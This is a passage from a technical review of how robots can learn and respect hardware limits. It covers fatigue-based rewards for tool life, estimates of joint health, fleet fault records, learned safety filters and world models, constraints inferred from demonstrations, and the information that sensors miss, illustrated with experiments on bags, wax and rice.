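After each episode, the software calculated the stress in the tool by finite element analysis, which divides an object into many small elements and works out the stress in each from the forces on the whole. An algorithm called rainflow counting then sorted each element's irregular stress history into cycles of known size. The S-N curve and Miner's rule converted these cycles into damage Dᵢ for element i. Because one broken element can ruin the tool, its remaining life is that of the worst element:

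η = minᵢ (1/Dᵢ − 1)

If the worst element accumulates 0.001 of damage in one episode, the tool should survive another 999 repetitions. Because a single short episode is enough to estimate the tool's whole life, this measure avoids the delay that makes motor temperature a weak training signal.

The policy earned the life reward only when it completed the task, because otherwise it could have preserved the tool by barely using it. The team did not know in advance how long each tool could last, so they scaled the reward to the range of lifetimes in recent successful episodes. They also spread the reward backwards over the episode's steps so that early movements received some of the credit.

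In simulation, the tools lasted longer than with a policy trained on the task alone: 1.33 to 8.01 times as long in the pushing task, and 4.61 and 6.49 times as long in the door task. The robot pushed the cylinder about as accurately as before. A policy trained to minimise torque at the end of the arm did less well overall, because a contact point that needs little torque can still concentrate stress in a thin part of the tool. A torque penalty is therefore an unreliable substitute for a damage estimate.

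Wu and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm until the tools broke, with three trials for each combination. They cut small notches into the tools to make them fail sooner, so the ratios in the table are more informative than the absolute numbers.

| Task | Tool | Uses, trained on task only | Uses, trained on task and tool life | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 1 | 844 | 1,682 | 1.99× |
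| Pushing | 2 | 281 | Over 900 | Over 3× |
| Door | 1 | 611 | Over 1,900 | Over 3× |
| Door | 2 | 522 | 824 | 1.57× |

"Over" means the team stopped the test before the tool broke. Every tool lasted longer, but the size of the gain did not always match the simulation. For the second tool in the door task, the simulation predicted a factor of 6.49, but the real factor was 1.57.

The method cannot update a policy on the running robot without stress data. Finite element analysis needs the full history of forces on the tool, and the real arm did not measure the stress inside the tool. Wu and colleagues say a user must either run a matching simulation alongside the robot or, as they did, rely on a policy trained beforehand. Such a policy handles a new tool and a nearly broken one the same way. It also has no threshold at which the robot should put the tool down, since tool life enters the training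 only as a reward.

### Estimating how much strength a joint has left

A robot can also look for the effects of wear in its own movements. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint a health value h between 0 and 1:

executed action = h × commanded action

A joint with h = 0.6 carries out 60 per cent of each command. A network called HealthNet estimates h for every joint from the observations and commands of the last ten steps. The policy receives these estimates along with its usual inputs and can shift work to stronger joints. The simulator sets h during training, so HealthNet can learn from the correct values.

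An ordinary policy controlling a simulated Unitree Go2 with weakened joints earned an average reward of 12.4 per episode on flat ground. Training with weakened joints but no health estimates raised this to 18.2, and adding the estimates raised it to 36.1. The success rate of a simulated arm stacking cubes rose from 12.2 per cent with the ordinary policy to 27.4 per cent with the estimates.

These results all come from simulation, and h generally stayed fixed within an episode. The simulated faults also differ from some real ones. On the Go2, h scales how far a joint's target moves from its default position, not the torque the motor can produce. A joint with h = 0 would therefore still be driven toward its default position, whereas a joint whose motor has lost power goes limp. Zhang and colleagues leave real hardware and strength that changes over time to future work.

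*CAPABLE*, a separate project (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026), adapts a vision-language-action model to faulty joints without retraining it. A network compares each joint's recent movement with the commands sent to the arm, accounting for how that joint moves the gripper in the current pose. A small additional policy then corrects the model's commands by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. No one specifies which joint is faulty. Since the same network processes all seven joints, it can apply what it learned from one joint's failure to another's.

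The team trained the system with locks on four joints of a simulated arm and tested it with a fifth joint locked, across 28 tasks. The original model succeeded in 24.8 per cent of these trials, and the corrections raised this to 59.3 per cent. A baseline of the same size, which processed the history of all joints together, reached 41.9 per cent.

Other simulated faults were closer to wear. Khoshnazar and colleagues' design raised success from 40.6 to 64.2 per cent when the joint had extra friction, again ahead of the baseline. When the arm partly lost strength, the design raised success from 44.2 to 62.3 per cent, but the simpler baseline reached 64.1. They attribute this lack of advantage to partial loss coming in degrees, unlike the locks used in training.

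On a real Franka Panda, CAPABLE succeeded in 24 of 30 trials and the baseline in 13. However, every joint was healthy, and the team used software to hold one at a fixed angle because physically blocking it could have triggered the arm's protective reflex. A joint that really jams might therefore stop the arm before the policy can adapt.

### Why a weak joint is different from one about to break

HealthNet and CAPABLE estimate what a joint can do now. A gear tooth with a growing crack may transmit full torque until it snaps, so the gearbox could have a Miner's damage of 0.95 but a health value of 1, which would fall only after the break. A low battery or a hot motor can also weaken a joint, and so lower its health value, without causing lasting damage.

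Some wear can be noticed before a joint fails, for example as friction that rises over weeks. An estimator might detect the rise, but predicting the failure would also require knowing how much friction similar joints had shortly before they failed.

Adapting to a weak joint can also make other failures happen sooner. If a policy protects a weak knee by putting 20 per cent more stress on the other knees, each cycle does about 2.5 times as much damage to them, assuming b = 5 in Basquin's law. Neither method tracks this damage, so adaptation could improve a robot's walking in the short term while shortening its life.

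### Fault records from working robots

Records of robots at work show how often hardware faults interrupt them, but these records usually cover short periods. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) documents a day on which 96 two-armed robots practised packing phones into boxes. Over 660 robot-hours, 22 of the robots had 30 fault incidents. Nineteen began with computing or network problems, and two involved robots that were not ready, for instance because they had no power. The other nine were hardware faults in the chassis, joints, battery or sensors. They affected six robots and lasted a median of 8 minutes, with a maximum of 72. All 30 incidents took up 1.3 per cent of the robots' time.

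This amounts to one hardware fault per 73 robot-hours. With only nine events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 39 to one per 160 hours, even if the faults were independent, which they probably were not, since some robots had more than one. The record is useful for planning repairs to a similar fleet but not very useful for studying wear, because it covers a single day and groups joint faults with battery and sensor faults.

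*System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) describes a mahjong-playing robot that ran continuously for longer. It attributes 11 failures to hardware, such as the gripper closing inconsistently, and 9 to perception or reasoning. Minor hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous operation.

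The rise appears in a smoothed curve from one system, without error bars, so other designers cannot adopt 20,000 seconds as a threshold. The curve also measures running time within a single day. If the robot starts the next day with few errors again, heat or drifting calibration would explain the rise better than permanent wear. A designer could reasonably test robots for a full working day instead of an hour.

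In *Practice Is Not Free* (November 2026), Telrandhe and Sharma recorded what each attempt used up as a hobby-grade arm practised moving a cube into a tray and back. They compared two rules over five sessions and 51 minutes of robot time. The first rule let the robot keep trying as long as it could reach the cube, and the second added that it should ask for help after two failures in a row.

| Cost per success | Keep trying | Ask after two failures |
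|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 50 s | 57 s |
| Joint travel, all joints | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Human interventions | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

The sample is too small to say which rule is better. The success rates, 79 and 66 per cent, were not statistically different, and most of the extra human time went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach. The measurements show that failures wear the hardware as well as take time, since failed attempts took 27 per cent of the arm's execution time under the first rule and 36 per cent under the second.

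Telrandhe and Sharma use joint travel as a proxy for wear and have not yet compared it with motor current or temperature. The measure is crude because, by Miner's rule, a degree of travel under a heavy load does far more damage than a degree under a light one. It also misses any wear on a servo that strains against the tray without moving.

None of these three records covers a part from new to broken, and a gearbox that typically lasts thousands of hours would rarely fail in samples this short. Logging the load on each joint alongside its movement would let a designer count load cycles and, if each gearbox's S-N curve had been measured, keep a running total of its damage.

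## Learning a limit from failures and demonstrations

Keeping a running total of gear damage requires an S-N curve, and forecasting temperature requires a heat balance. For some limits, nobody has such an equation, but a designer can have a learning algorithm infer the limit from recordings of failures or of careful people doing the task without failing. Researchers have tested both approaches mainly on collisions, spills and toppled objects, so the results need some adapting before they apply to motors and gears.

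### Labelling failures and looking ahead

To learn from failures, a person or a program labels each recorded moment as safe or failed, and a neural network learns to predict the label. The network's output is a margin ℓ, which should be positive for safe moments and negative for failed ones. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train it by minimising the sum of two averages:

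mean over safe moments of max(0, δ − ℓ) + mean over failed moments of max(0, δ + ℓ)

The constant δ keeps the network from predicting a margin of zero everywhere. With δ = 0.75, a safe moment with a margin of 0.2 adds 0.55 to the loss, while one with a margin of 0.9 adds nothing. Hardware faults can be easier to label than spills, because a drive that records an error code when it trips labels the fault automatically.

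The margin describes only the present. To find out whether the robot can still avoid failure, the algorithm learns a value V:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The value of taking action a in state s, Q(s, a), is min{ℓ(s), V(s′)}, where s′ is the state that the action leads to. This is the smaller of the present margin and the best value attainable next. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

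Suppose a humanoid can either stand still or make a jump so high that the landing will trip its motor drives.

| State | Margin ℓ | What can follow | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 1 | Standing or airborne | 1 |
| Airborne | 0.6 | Tripped | −1 |
| Tripped | −1 | Tripped | −1 |

The calculation starts with V equal to the margins. An airborne robot can only land and trip, so its value drops to min(0.6, −1) = −1. A standing robot can keep standing, so its value stays at min(1, max(1, −1)) = 1. Waiting therefore has a Q of 1, and jumping has a Q of min(1, −1) = −1. A filter that uses Q blocks the jump while the robot is on the ground, even though the margin stays positive in mid-air.

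The starting point matters in this example. Any number x between −1 and 1 satisfies x = min(1, max(x, −1)), so the equation by itself does not settle the value of standing. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a study of humanoid safety, credits Fisac and colleagues with the usual remedy, a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s) + γ·min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

This version has exactly one solution. With γ = 0.9, the three values are 1, −0.84 and −1, so the filter makes the same decisions.

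Learned values can provide this kind of foresight. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In a recording where both fell, the learned value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip, but the failure classifier didn't react until step 28, when they were down.

### From Recovery RL to world models

An older method estimates a probability instead of a worst margin. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a safety critic to predict the discounted probability of a future violation:

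Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

The cost c is 1 if the current state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. When the estimated risk of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a second policy trained to lower the risk takes over. The critic averages over the actions the robot's current policies would take next, whereas V assumes the robot takes the best available action.

The team collected violations on purpose before training. They steered the robot towards the nearest obstacle, or added noise to a simulated arm's movements near a group of blocks, making it likely to topple them. In the block task, performance fell sharply if they skipped this preparation, but much less if they prepared the critic and the recovery policy and then stopped updating them, so most of the benefit came from data gathered in advance. About 1,000 recorded time steps were enough for good performance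 on that task. On a real da Vinci surgical research arm, which had to reach a target past printed obstacles using camera images, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method, with three runs per method.

World models reduce the need for further violations. Nakamura and colleagues first train a world model on recordings, then learn V from sequences that the model predicts, so learning V damages nothing. They tested the approach on a Franka Research 3 arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The data were 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. The team labelled the spills by hand.

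To get a policy that spilled often, they trained one on lifts from the closed end of the bag, with the opening sealed during the demonstrations. With the seal removed, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. The filter reduced this to 4, and in 3 of those only a single sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 trials with or without it.

Experiments on the simulated block task compared the filter based on V with one based on estimated risk, similar to Recovery RL's critic. In 50 trials per method, the unfiltered policy knocked over a block 36 per cent of the time. With a risk threshold of 0.1, the risk filter reduced this to 28 per cent and left 4 per cent of trials unfinished. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced violations only to 22 per cent and left 70 per cent of trials unfinished. The filter based on V had 20 per cent violations and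 no unfinished trials. Its lower sensitivity to the threshold would help a designer who has to choose one without many test failures.

Gaps in the recordings can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model on recordings with no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. On the real arm, the filter still worked with bags of a different colour, but failed to prevent spills from some stiffer bags of another brand. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows that a world model with no data on a particular failure can predict a harmless outcome where the real robot would fail.

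*When World Models Lie* (2026) makes the safety filter more cautious as the observed prediction error grows. This could help with a joint whose friction is rising, since its movements would gradually depart from the predictions. It would help less with a drive that behaves normally until it trips, because the prediction error would become large only when the fault occurred.

Designers also have to decide where to use the failure labels. Mootz and colleagues describe three options: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, adding a safety term to the world model's training, or training a separate encoder only on the labels. For hardware, the first option is the riskiest if the world model has already discarded a faint sign of strain.

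### Smoother corrections and limits set at run time

A filter that switches abruptly to a backup can prevent failures and still make the robot useless. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, address this with a version of the barrier condition for discrete time steps. Leaving out a small safety offset, it is

Q(s, a) ≥ α·V(s)

where α is between 0 and 1. If V is 1 and α is 0.9, the filter accepts any action that keeps the value at 0.9 or more. Among the acceptable actions it has sampled, it picks the one most similar to the policy's proposal.

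This requires a value that falls gradually as failure approaches, but a classifier trained on two labels tends to jump from one extreme to the other. With a power limiter, a value that jumps would give nearly the same score to a gentle movement and to one close to the threshold. The team added a penalty on steep changes in the margin during training. In a simulated driving task, the penalty cut the largest single-step jump by 86 per cent, from 1.2 to 0.17, without extra labels. They also trained the value on actions from the task policy as well as the backup policy. Before, the value was unreliable for ordinary task movements because the backup policy seldom made them.

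On the bag task, the team ran 60 trials per method with a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps. They trained the world model on 735 recordings.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Abrupt switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth barrier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the abrupt filter, the robot stalled every time it would otherwise have spilled. The smooth barrier also guided the policy towards safe grasps, and it could compare 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds. It has no formal guarantee, because the world model, margin and value can each contain errors.

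These filters have their constraint fixed during training. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let a user specify it at run time with a picture of the outcome to avoid. An encoder converts the picture and the current camera view into vectors, and the margin depends on how similar the vectors are:

ℓ = −similarity(current view, forbidden view)

During training, the team treated randomly chosen images from their recordings as forbidden, so the value function learned to handle many constraints. They set the failure threshold by conformal calibration, aiming to miss at most 10 per cent of failures on the real robot. That guarantee covers the similarity score but not the learned value, which the filter compares with the threshold.

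A Franka arm used the filter while sweeping small objects across a table. The team replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards different forbidden regions, and fewer than 2 per cent of the resulting states were closer to the region than allowed. The filter also handled a region that lay between two others. The team had trained a separate fixed filter for each of those two, and neither detected the region between them. However, AnySafe relies on the forbidden image resembling ones in the world model's training data, and it needs detailed labels to learn a useful measure of similarity.

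For hardware limits, this approach would be useful mainly because an installer could change the constraint without retraining the filter. But the installer cannot specify a winding temperature with a photograph. They would have to use sensor readings recorded just before a fault instead, and Agrawal and colleagues tested only images.

### Inferring a limit from careful demonstrators

Learning from demonstrations does not require recorded failures. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) look for behaviour that an expert avoided even though it would have earned more reward. Their algorithm trains a policy to maximise the known reward, then picks the constraint that best separates this policy's behaviour from the expert's. It retrains the policy under that constraint and repeats the process.

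Many constraints can fit the same demonstrations. With the earlier joint, whose drive cuts out at 1,000 watts, experts move a heavy load using 80 newton-metres at 12 radians per second, or 960 watts, although a faster movement would save time. Either a power limit of 1,000 watts or a speed limit of 12 radians per second would explain this. If the experts also move a light load using 40 newton-metres at 18 radians per second, or 720 watts, the speed limit no longer fits. A rule that limits speed to 12 radians per second only above 60 newton-metres still fits both movements, so the designer needs demonstrations of more tasks to rule it out.

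With a single task, the algorithm may forbid everything the expert did not do. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring one constraint to fit several tasks with different rewards. They prove that the true constraint can be identified uniquely, apart from its scale, but only under conditions they describe as strong. There must be as many distinct expert policies as combinations of state and action, and none may be a mixture of the others. The constraint must also reduce the reward each expert earns. A small model with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need 10,000 such policies.

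A weaker theorem is more useful in practice. If the set of candidate constraints includes the true one, enough rounds of the single-task algorithm yield a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint only slightly more than the expert does. This holds even if the algorithm never finds the true constraint. Both results assume the rewards are known, and all the experiments are in simulation.

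*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the rewards are known. It uses the fact that, when safety means keeping expected total cost within a budget, a mixture of safe policies is also safe. For example, a robot that randomly picks one of two safe policies for each run has an expected cost between theirs.

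The method summarises each demonstrated policy by its expected totals of chosen features, such as squared torque at each joint. Suppose one policy has totals of 60 at the knee and 20 at the hip, and another has 20 and 60. A policy with 40 and 40 is halfway between them, so it counts as safe. A policy with 50 and 50 is not between them, so it does not count as safe, although it may be harmless. Without further assumptions, no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe.

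The safety theorem assumes that every demonstrated policy respects the limits and that each cost is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Only the separate proof that the method eventually finds the best safe policy requires the demonstrators to be optimal or nearly optimal.

A plausible choice of features can invalidate the guarantee for gear wear. If b is 5 in Basquin's law, damage grows with the fifth power of the load. Suppose a demonstrated policy uses 10 newton-metres in every load cycle, and a new one uses 20 in a quarter of its cycles and none in the rest. Both have an average squared torque of 100, so a method that records only squared torque treats them as equally safe, even though the new policy does eight times as much damage. Adding the fifth power as a feature would solve the problem, but the designer would have to know most of the equation already to choose it.

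### What demonstrations leave out about hardware

An inferred constraint may also reflect the abilities of the demonstrator's robot more than the limit being learned. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an idealised form of constraint inference recovers all the states from which that robot cannot avoid failure, including those where it has already failed. A careful driver, for example, avoids both hitting trees and approaching them too fast to turn away, and a learner cannot tell the two apart from the demonstrations.

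On the same robot this can be useful, because a safety filter needs to know which states make failure unavoidable. It becomes a problem when the hardware changes. A joint moving at 2 radians per second needs 0.2 radians to stop if it can brake at 10 radians per second squared. If a heavier load or a weaker motor limits braking to 5 radians per second squared, the joint needs 0.4 radians. A constraint inferred from the first joint would let the second one hit its end stop.

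A more basic difficulty is that demonstrations show a limit only if the demonstrator knows about it or at least responds to it. People who operate an arm remotely do not feel its motor windings getting hot. If they work slowly throughout, their recordings are consistent with almost any power limit above the levels they used. An algorithm that forbids anything faster than the demonstrations would protect the drive, but it would also rule out much of the speed that someone might want from a learned policy.

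Even the assumption that the demonstrations were safe may not hold for wear, because a robot can finish a hundred demonstrations without a fault while wearing out its gears ten times faster than its owner would accept. The algorithm would then learn from the recordings that this rate of damage is allowed. A useful demonstrator for wear would be a technician who has broken several gearboxes and changed their habits as a result, and the recordings would have to include both heavy and light work.

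### Rare failures and late labels

Failure classifiers can be trained without a knowledgeable demonstrator, but they need examples of failures. The fleet of phone-packing robots had nine hardware faults in 660 robot-hours. The first bag experiment had 150 recordings of spills, and collecting that many faults at the fleet's rate would take about 11,000 robot-hours. A classifier for any one kind of fault would have far fewer examples.

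Late labels are harder to fix with more data. If a gear tooth breaks after 500,000 load cycles, the label marks the moment it broke, but the cause is spread over all those cycles. The movement just before the break may have been gentle, and a classifier trained on these labels could associate it with failure.

Even when the state contains the right information, the discount factor limits how far ahead V can warn. Assume that the margin is 1 until the failure and −1 afterwards, and that the failure is unavoidable. The discounted equation then gives a value k steps before the failure of

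V = 1 − 2γᵏ

With γ = 0.995, the value used in the smooth-barrier experiments, V is negative only within the last 138 steps before a failure. At 15 steps per second, the rate in the first bag experiment, that gives about 9 seconds of warning, which is ample for a spill and probably for a landing that overloads the battery. A Go2 motor has a thermal time constant of about 14 minutes, or 12,600 steps at that rate. For V to turn negative that far ahead, γ would have to be at least 0.99994, and small errors in the world model could build up over thousands of steps. A margin that shrinks steadily as the motor warms would give earlier warning, but it requires a temperature reading or a model of the heat. Another option is to use a heat filter that takes a step every few seconds and a separate filter for fast movements.

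### Provoking faults and pooling them

Designers can provoke failures in simulation, on parts they are willing to break, or on a real robot in a controlled test. They can also combine records from many robots.

Simulation is the easiest way to get examples of failure, but it cannot produce faults that nobody has modelled. It is more useful when engineers know a limit but the robot cannot evaluate it directly. The simulator can then label states using information that the real robot lacks, and the filter learns to predict those labels from the robot's sensors. Nakamura and colleagues did this for their simulated car, using its true position to label camera images.

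Failures are easier to collect on real hardware when the fault doesn't damage the robot. The Go2's thermal shutdowns caused no reported damage. The suspended tests used to find out how a power limiter behaves could also supply labelled failures.

A gearbox, by contrast, can fail only once before it needs replacing. Notching the gears, as Wu and colleagues did with their plastic tools, would speed up a test, but notched gears might crack somewhere normal gears would not. With only a few gearboxes to spare, engineers would learn more by fitting the constants of a fatigue equation than by training a classifier, because the equation already relates failures at different loads, while a classifier has to learn that relationship from examples.

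Pooling data across a fleet partly solves the problem that hardware faults are rare. At the rate recorded on one day, the phone-packing fleet would accumulate 150 faults in about 17 days. To learn from them, its operators would have to store each robot's maintenance history and the loads, temperatures and commands that preceded each fault. Otherwise, a classifier might label the same movement safe on one robot and unsafe on another, with no information to explain the difference.

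Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) show in *CrossSafe* that a filter can learn from several kinds of robot. They trained one value function and one backup policy on four two-armed robots and tested them on a fifth, leaving out each of the five in turn. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions on robots it had not been trained on, and training on four robots worked better than training on one.

This transfer depends on a description of each robot's shape. The filter receives the position, orientation and speed of every link, calculated from the robot's description file. These largely determine whether an arm will hit something, but not whether its gearbox will crack or its drive will trip. A pooled hardware filter would need an equivalent description of the motors, drives and gears, including their age.

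When an operator stops a robot because a joint is grinding or smells hot, the stop could provide a label while the part may still be repairable. Nakamura and colleagues mention earlier work that learned about failure states from human interventions. The operator would have to record the reason for each stop, since people also stop robots to avoid a collision or save time. Recovery RL suggests a way to get more of these labels. In most of its tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred, so the signal that activated it could have called a person instead.

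The absence of a stop is much weaker evidence. An operator may not hear a worn bearing in a noisy factory, and a drive's power limiter activates without an audible warning. If a training program treats every uninterrupted minute as safe, the classifier will learn to overlook the problems the operator missed.

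## Limits the robot cannot sense

A safety filter cannot detect a coming failure that does not change its inputs. For example, two robots of the same model might have the same joint angles, motor currents and camera images, and their policies might propose the same high jump. One has new gears, which would survive the landing, and the other has a cracked tooth in its knee gearbox, which would break. A filter that receives only this information must make the same decision for both robots. If it allows the jump, the cracked tooth breaks, and if it refuses, the healthy robot is kept from a jump it could have made. Better labels, a larger network or more recordings would not change this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases.

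### Missing information and discarded information

Mootz and colleagues turn this argument into a proposition about filters built on world models. Let x be the true state of the robot and its surroundings, g(x) what the sensors measure, and E the encoder, so that the latent state is z = E(g(x)). The filter is a function r(z, u) that accepts or refuses a proposed action u. For any two states x and x′:

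(a) If E(g(x)) = E(g(x′)), the filter makes the same decision in both states, whatever the action.

(b) If g(x) = g(x′), then E(g(x)) = E(g(x′)) for every encoder E.

Part (a) holds because the filter depends on x only through z, so it treats an action the same way in both states. If the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter is wrong in one of them. Part (b) shows that a designer can fix this in software only if the sensors measure the difference between the states and the encoder discards it. A second encoder can then recover the difference, but no encoder can recover one that the sensors never measured.

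Mootz and colleagues tested the repairable case in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. The camera images show a block that does not appear in the readings of the ball's position and speed. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The world model's encoder had discarded the block, and a filter on its latent state gave the same decision for both scenes in every pair. A separate encoder received the same images but was trained only on safety labels, and its filter decided correctly in both scenes for 86 per cent of the pairs. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training raised the first filter's result only from 0 to 10 per cent.

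The researchers had calibrated all the filters to accept about 2 per cent of hazardous actions. The filter on the world model's latent state accepted 1.8 per cent of all hazardous actions, but 15.3 per cent of those that were hazardous because of the block. A filter can therefore have an acceptable average miss rate but a high miss rate for the hazard it cannot distinguish. The same could happen on a real robot if its developers calibrated a filter on frequent drive trips and rare gear failures together.

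### The minimum number of safe actions refused

A filter can avoid missing hazards by refusing whenever it cannot tell whether an action is safe, but it then refuses safe actions too. To measure how many safe actions are refused, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells and count the recorded outcomes in each. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

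Suppose a legged robot has made 1,050 landings, 50 of which tripped a motor drive. Trips are more likely when the battery is low.

| Landing speed | Full battery: safe | Full battery: tripped | Low battery: safe | Low battery: tripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 m/s | 400 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 m/s | 280 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 m/s | 140 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Above 3 m/s | 40 | 8 | 10 | 30 |

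If the robot does not measure its battery, each row is one cell. The last three rows all contain trips and hold 300, 150 and 50 safe landings, so the overlap is 500 of 1,000, or 50 per cent. With a battery sensor, each row splits into two cells. Only four of the eight cells contain trips, and they hold 20 + 10 + 40 + 10 = 80 safe landings, so the overlap falls to 8 per cent.

The overlap is also the smallest share of safe actions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ unsafe ones. The filter must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, including the aⱼ safe actions in that cell. The sum of these aⱼ divided by the total number of safe actions is the overlap, so the filter cannot refuse a smaller share. A filter that refuses only these cells achieves this minimum.

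Avoiding a few rare failures can mean refusing many safe landings. In the example without a battery sensor, accepting the two trips between 1 and 2 metres per second would reduce the share of safe landings refused from 50 to 20 per cent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether a trip causes a reset or a fall.

In the maze, the overlap was 96 to 97 per cent for the world model's latent state and 44 to 46 per cent for the separate safety encoder. These figures depend on cell size, and halving the number of latent cells raised both. They also do not limit a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell. With classifiers calibrated to miss about 2 per cent of hazards, the filter on the latent state refused 30 per cent of safe actions, far below its overlap, and the filter on the safety encoder refused 16 per cent. Overlap is therefore better for comparing two sets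 of inputs than for predicting how often a finished filter will refuse safe actions. The comparison did predict which filter would leave the robot more useful, as the planner reached 39 per cent of reachable goals with the filter on the latent state and 72 per cent with the one on the safety encoder, as many as without a filter.

### What a camera misses in hot wax and an opaque bottle

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied quantities that a camera cannot see, unlike the block in the maze. They used a real Franka arm and latent safety filters like those in the bag experiments.

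In the first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. The team trained two world models on 180 recorded lifts, one with images from an ordinary colour camera and the other with infrared images as well. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the camera-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of its 20. The camera-only filter tended to take over before the wax overheated, but its backup policy then left the pan where it was. In one recording of a lift, the camera-only world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating.

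The second experiment used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, which the arm had to avoid spilling. The team compared a camera-only world model with one that also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch did so once.

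Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the observations do not show whether the robot is breaking the limit at that moment. They call the rice problem a prediction gap, because the camera shows a spill clearly once it happens but gives too little warning. Robot hardware can have both gaps. A motor without a temperature sensor has an estimation gap for overheating, and a robot that does not track its battery's condition has a prediction gap for brownouts, which are obvious only when the voltage collapses.

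To detect an estimation gap before deployment, the team measures mutual information, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the safety label:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the label, safe or unsafe, and X is the observation. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before the observation, and H(Y | X) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score is the fraction of uncertainty removed, (H(Y) − H(Y | X))/H(Y), which lies between 0 and 1. For example, if 10 per cent of moments are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.469 bits. If a sensor divides the moments into two equal groups, with no unsafe moments in the first and 20 per cent in the second, the remaining uncertainty averages 0.361 bits and the score is (0.469 − 0.361)/0.469 = 0.23.

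In the wax experiment, the colour camera scored 0.221, the infrared camera 0.801, and the two together 0.853. A classifier using the colour camera was still right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for one using the infrared camera. The accuracies are closer than the scores because most moments are safe. In the example with 10 per cent unsafe moments, a program that always answered "safe" would be right 90 per cent of the time without any sensor.

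The scores are lower bounds, because the team estimated them by training a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output. A low score could mean the information is missing, the encoder discarded it, or the classifier failed to extract it. The wax scores come from only about four of the 40 recordings that the team set aside for this test.

In the rice experiment, the camera scored 0.962 for mutual information with the current label, because it shows spilled rice very well. This measure therefore does not detect a prediction gap. To test for one, the team gave the world model three observations, had it predict the outcome of a 16-step sequence, and compared the prediction with the actual outcome. The rice models with and without touch were both right about 98 per cent of the time overall, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times as often. Designers who run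 this test should look at the disagreements separately, because easy cases can dominate the average.

A filter can learn unsafe behaviour when the evidence of a failure arrives late. In a simulated version of the wax task, a vehicle starts in a hot region and must leave before it overheats, but the colour images show burn marks only after it has left. The camera-only policy learned to stay in the hot region, where it would overheat without any visible sign. With infrared images, the policy learned to drive out. Similarly, if a robot's drive reports overheating only after the motor stops, a filter trained on those reports could learn to keep the motor running.

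### Using a sensor only during training

The simplest remedy for an unsensed limit is to install the missing sensor. If the sensor is too expensive, large or fragile for the finished robot, developers may still be able to use it as a privileged sensor, which is available in training but not in operation.

Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the filter that received infrared images. If image brightness rises evenly over the infrared camera's range of 57 to 77 °C, the pan averaged about 67 °C when the third filter took over, with a standard deviation of about 4 °C. With the infrared filter, it averaged about 71 °C, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 °C.

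The privileged sensor had not made the temperature visible to the third model, whose mutual information score was only 0.15. Training had improved the model's predictions of what lifting does, so its response was good but poorly timed. The experiment did not penalise early lifting because the pan was always on a hotplate, and a filter that lifted it immediately every time would also have scored 100 per cent. On a robot with real work to do, early interventions would interfere more with the task.

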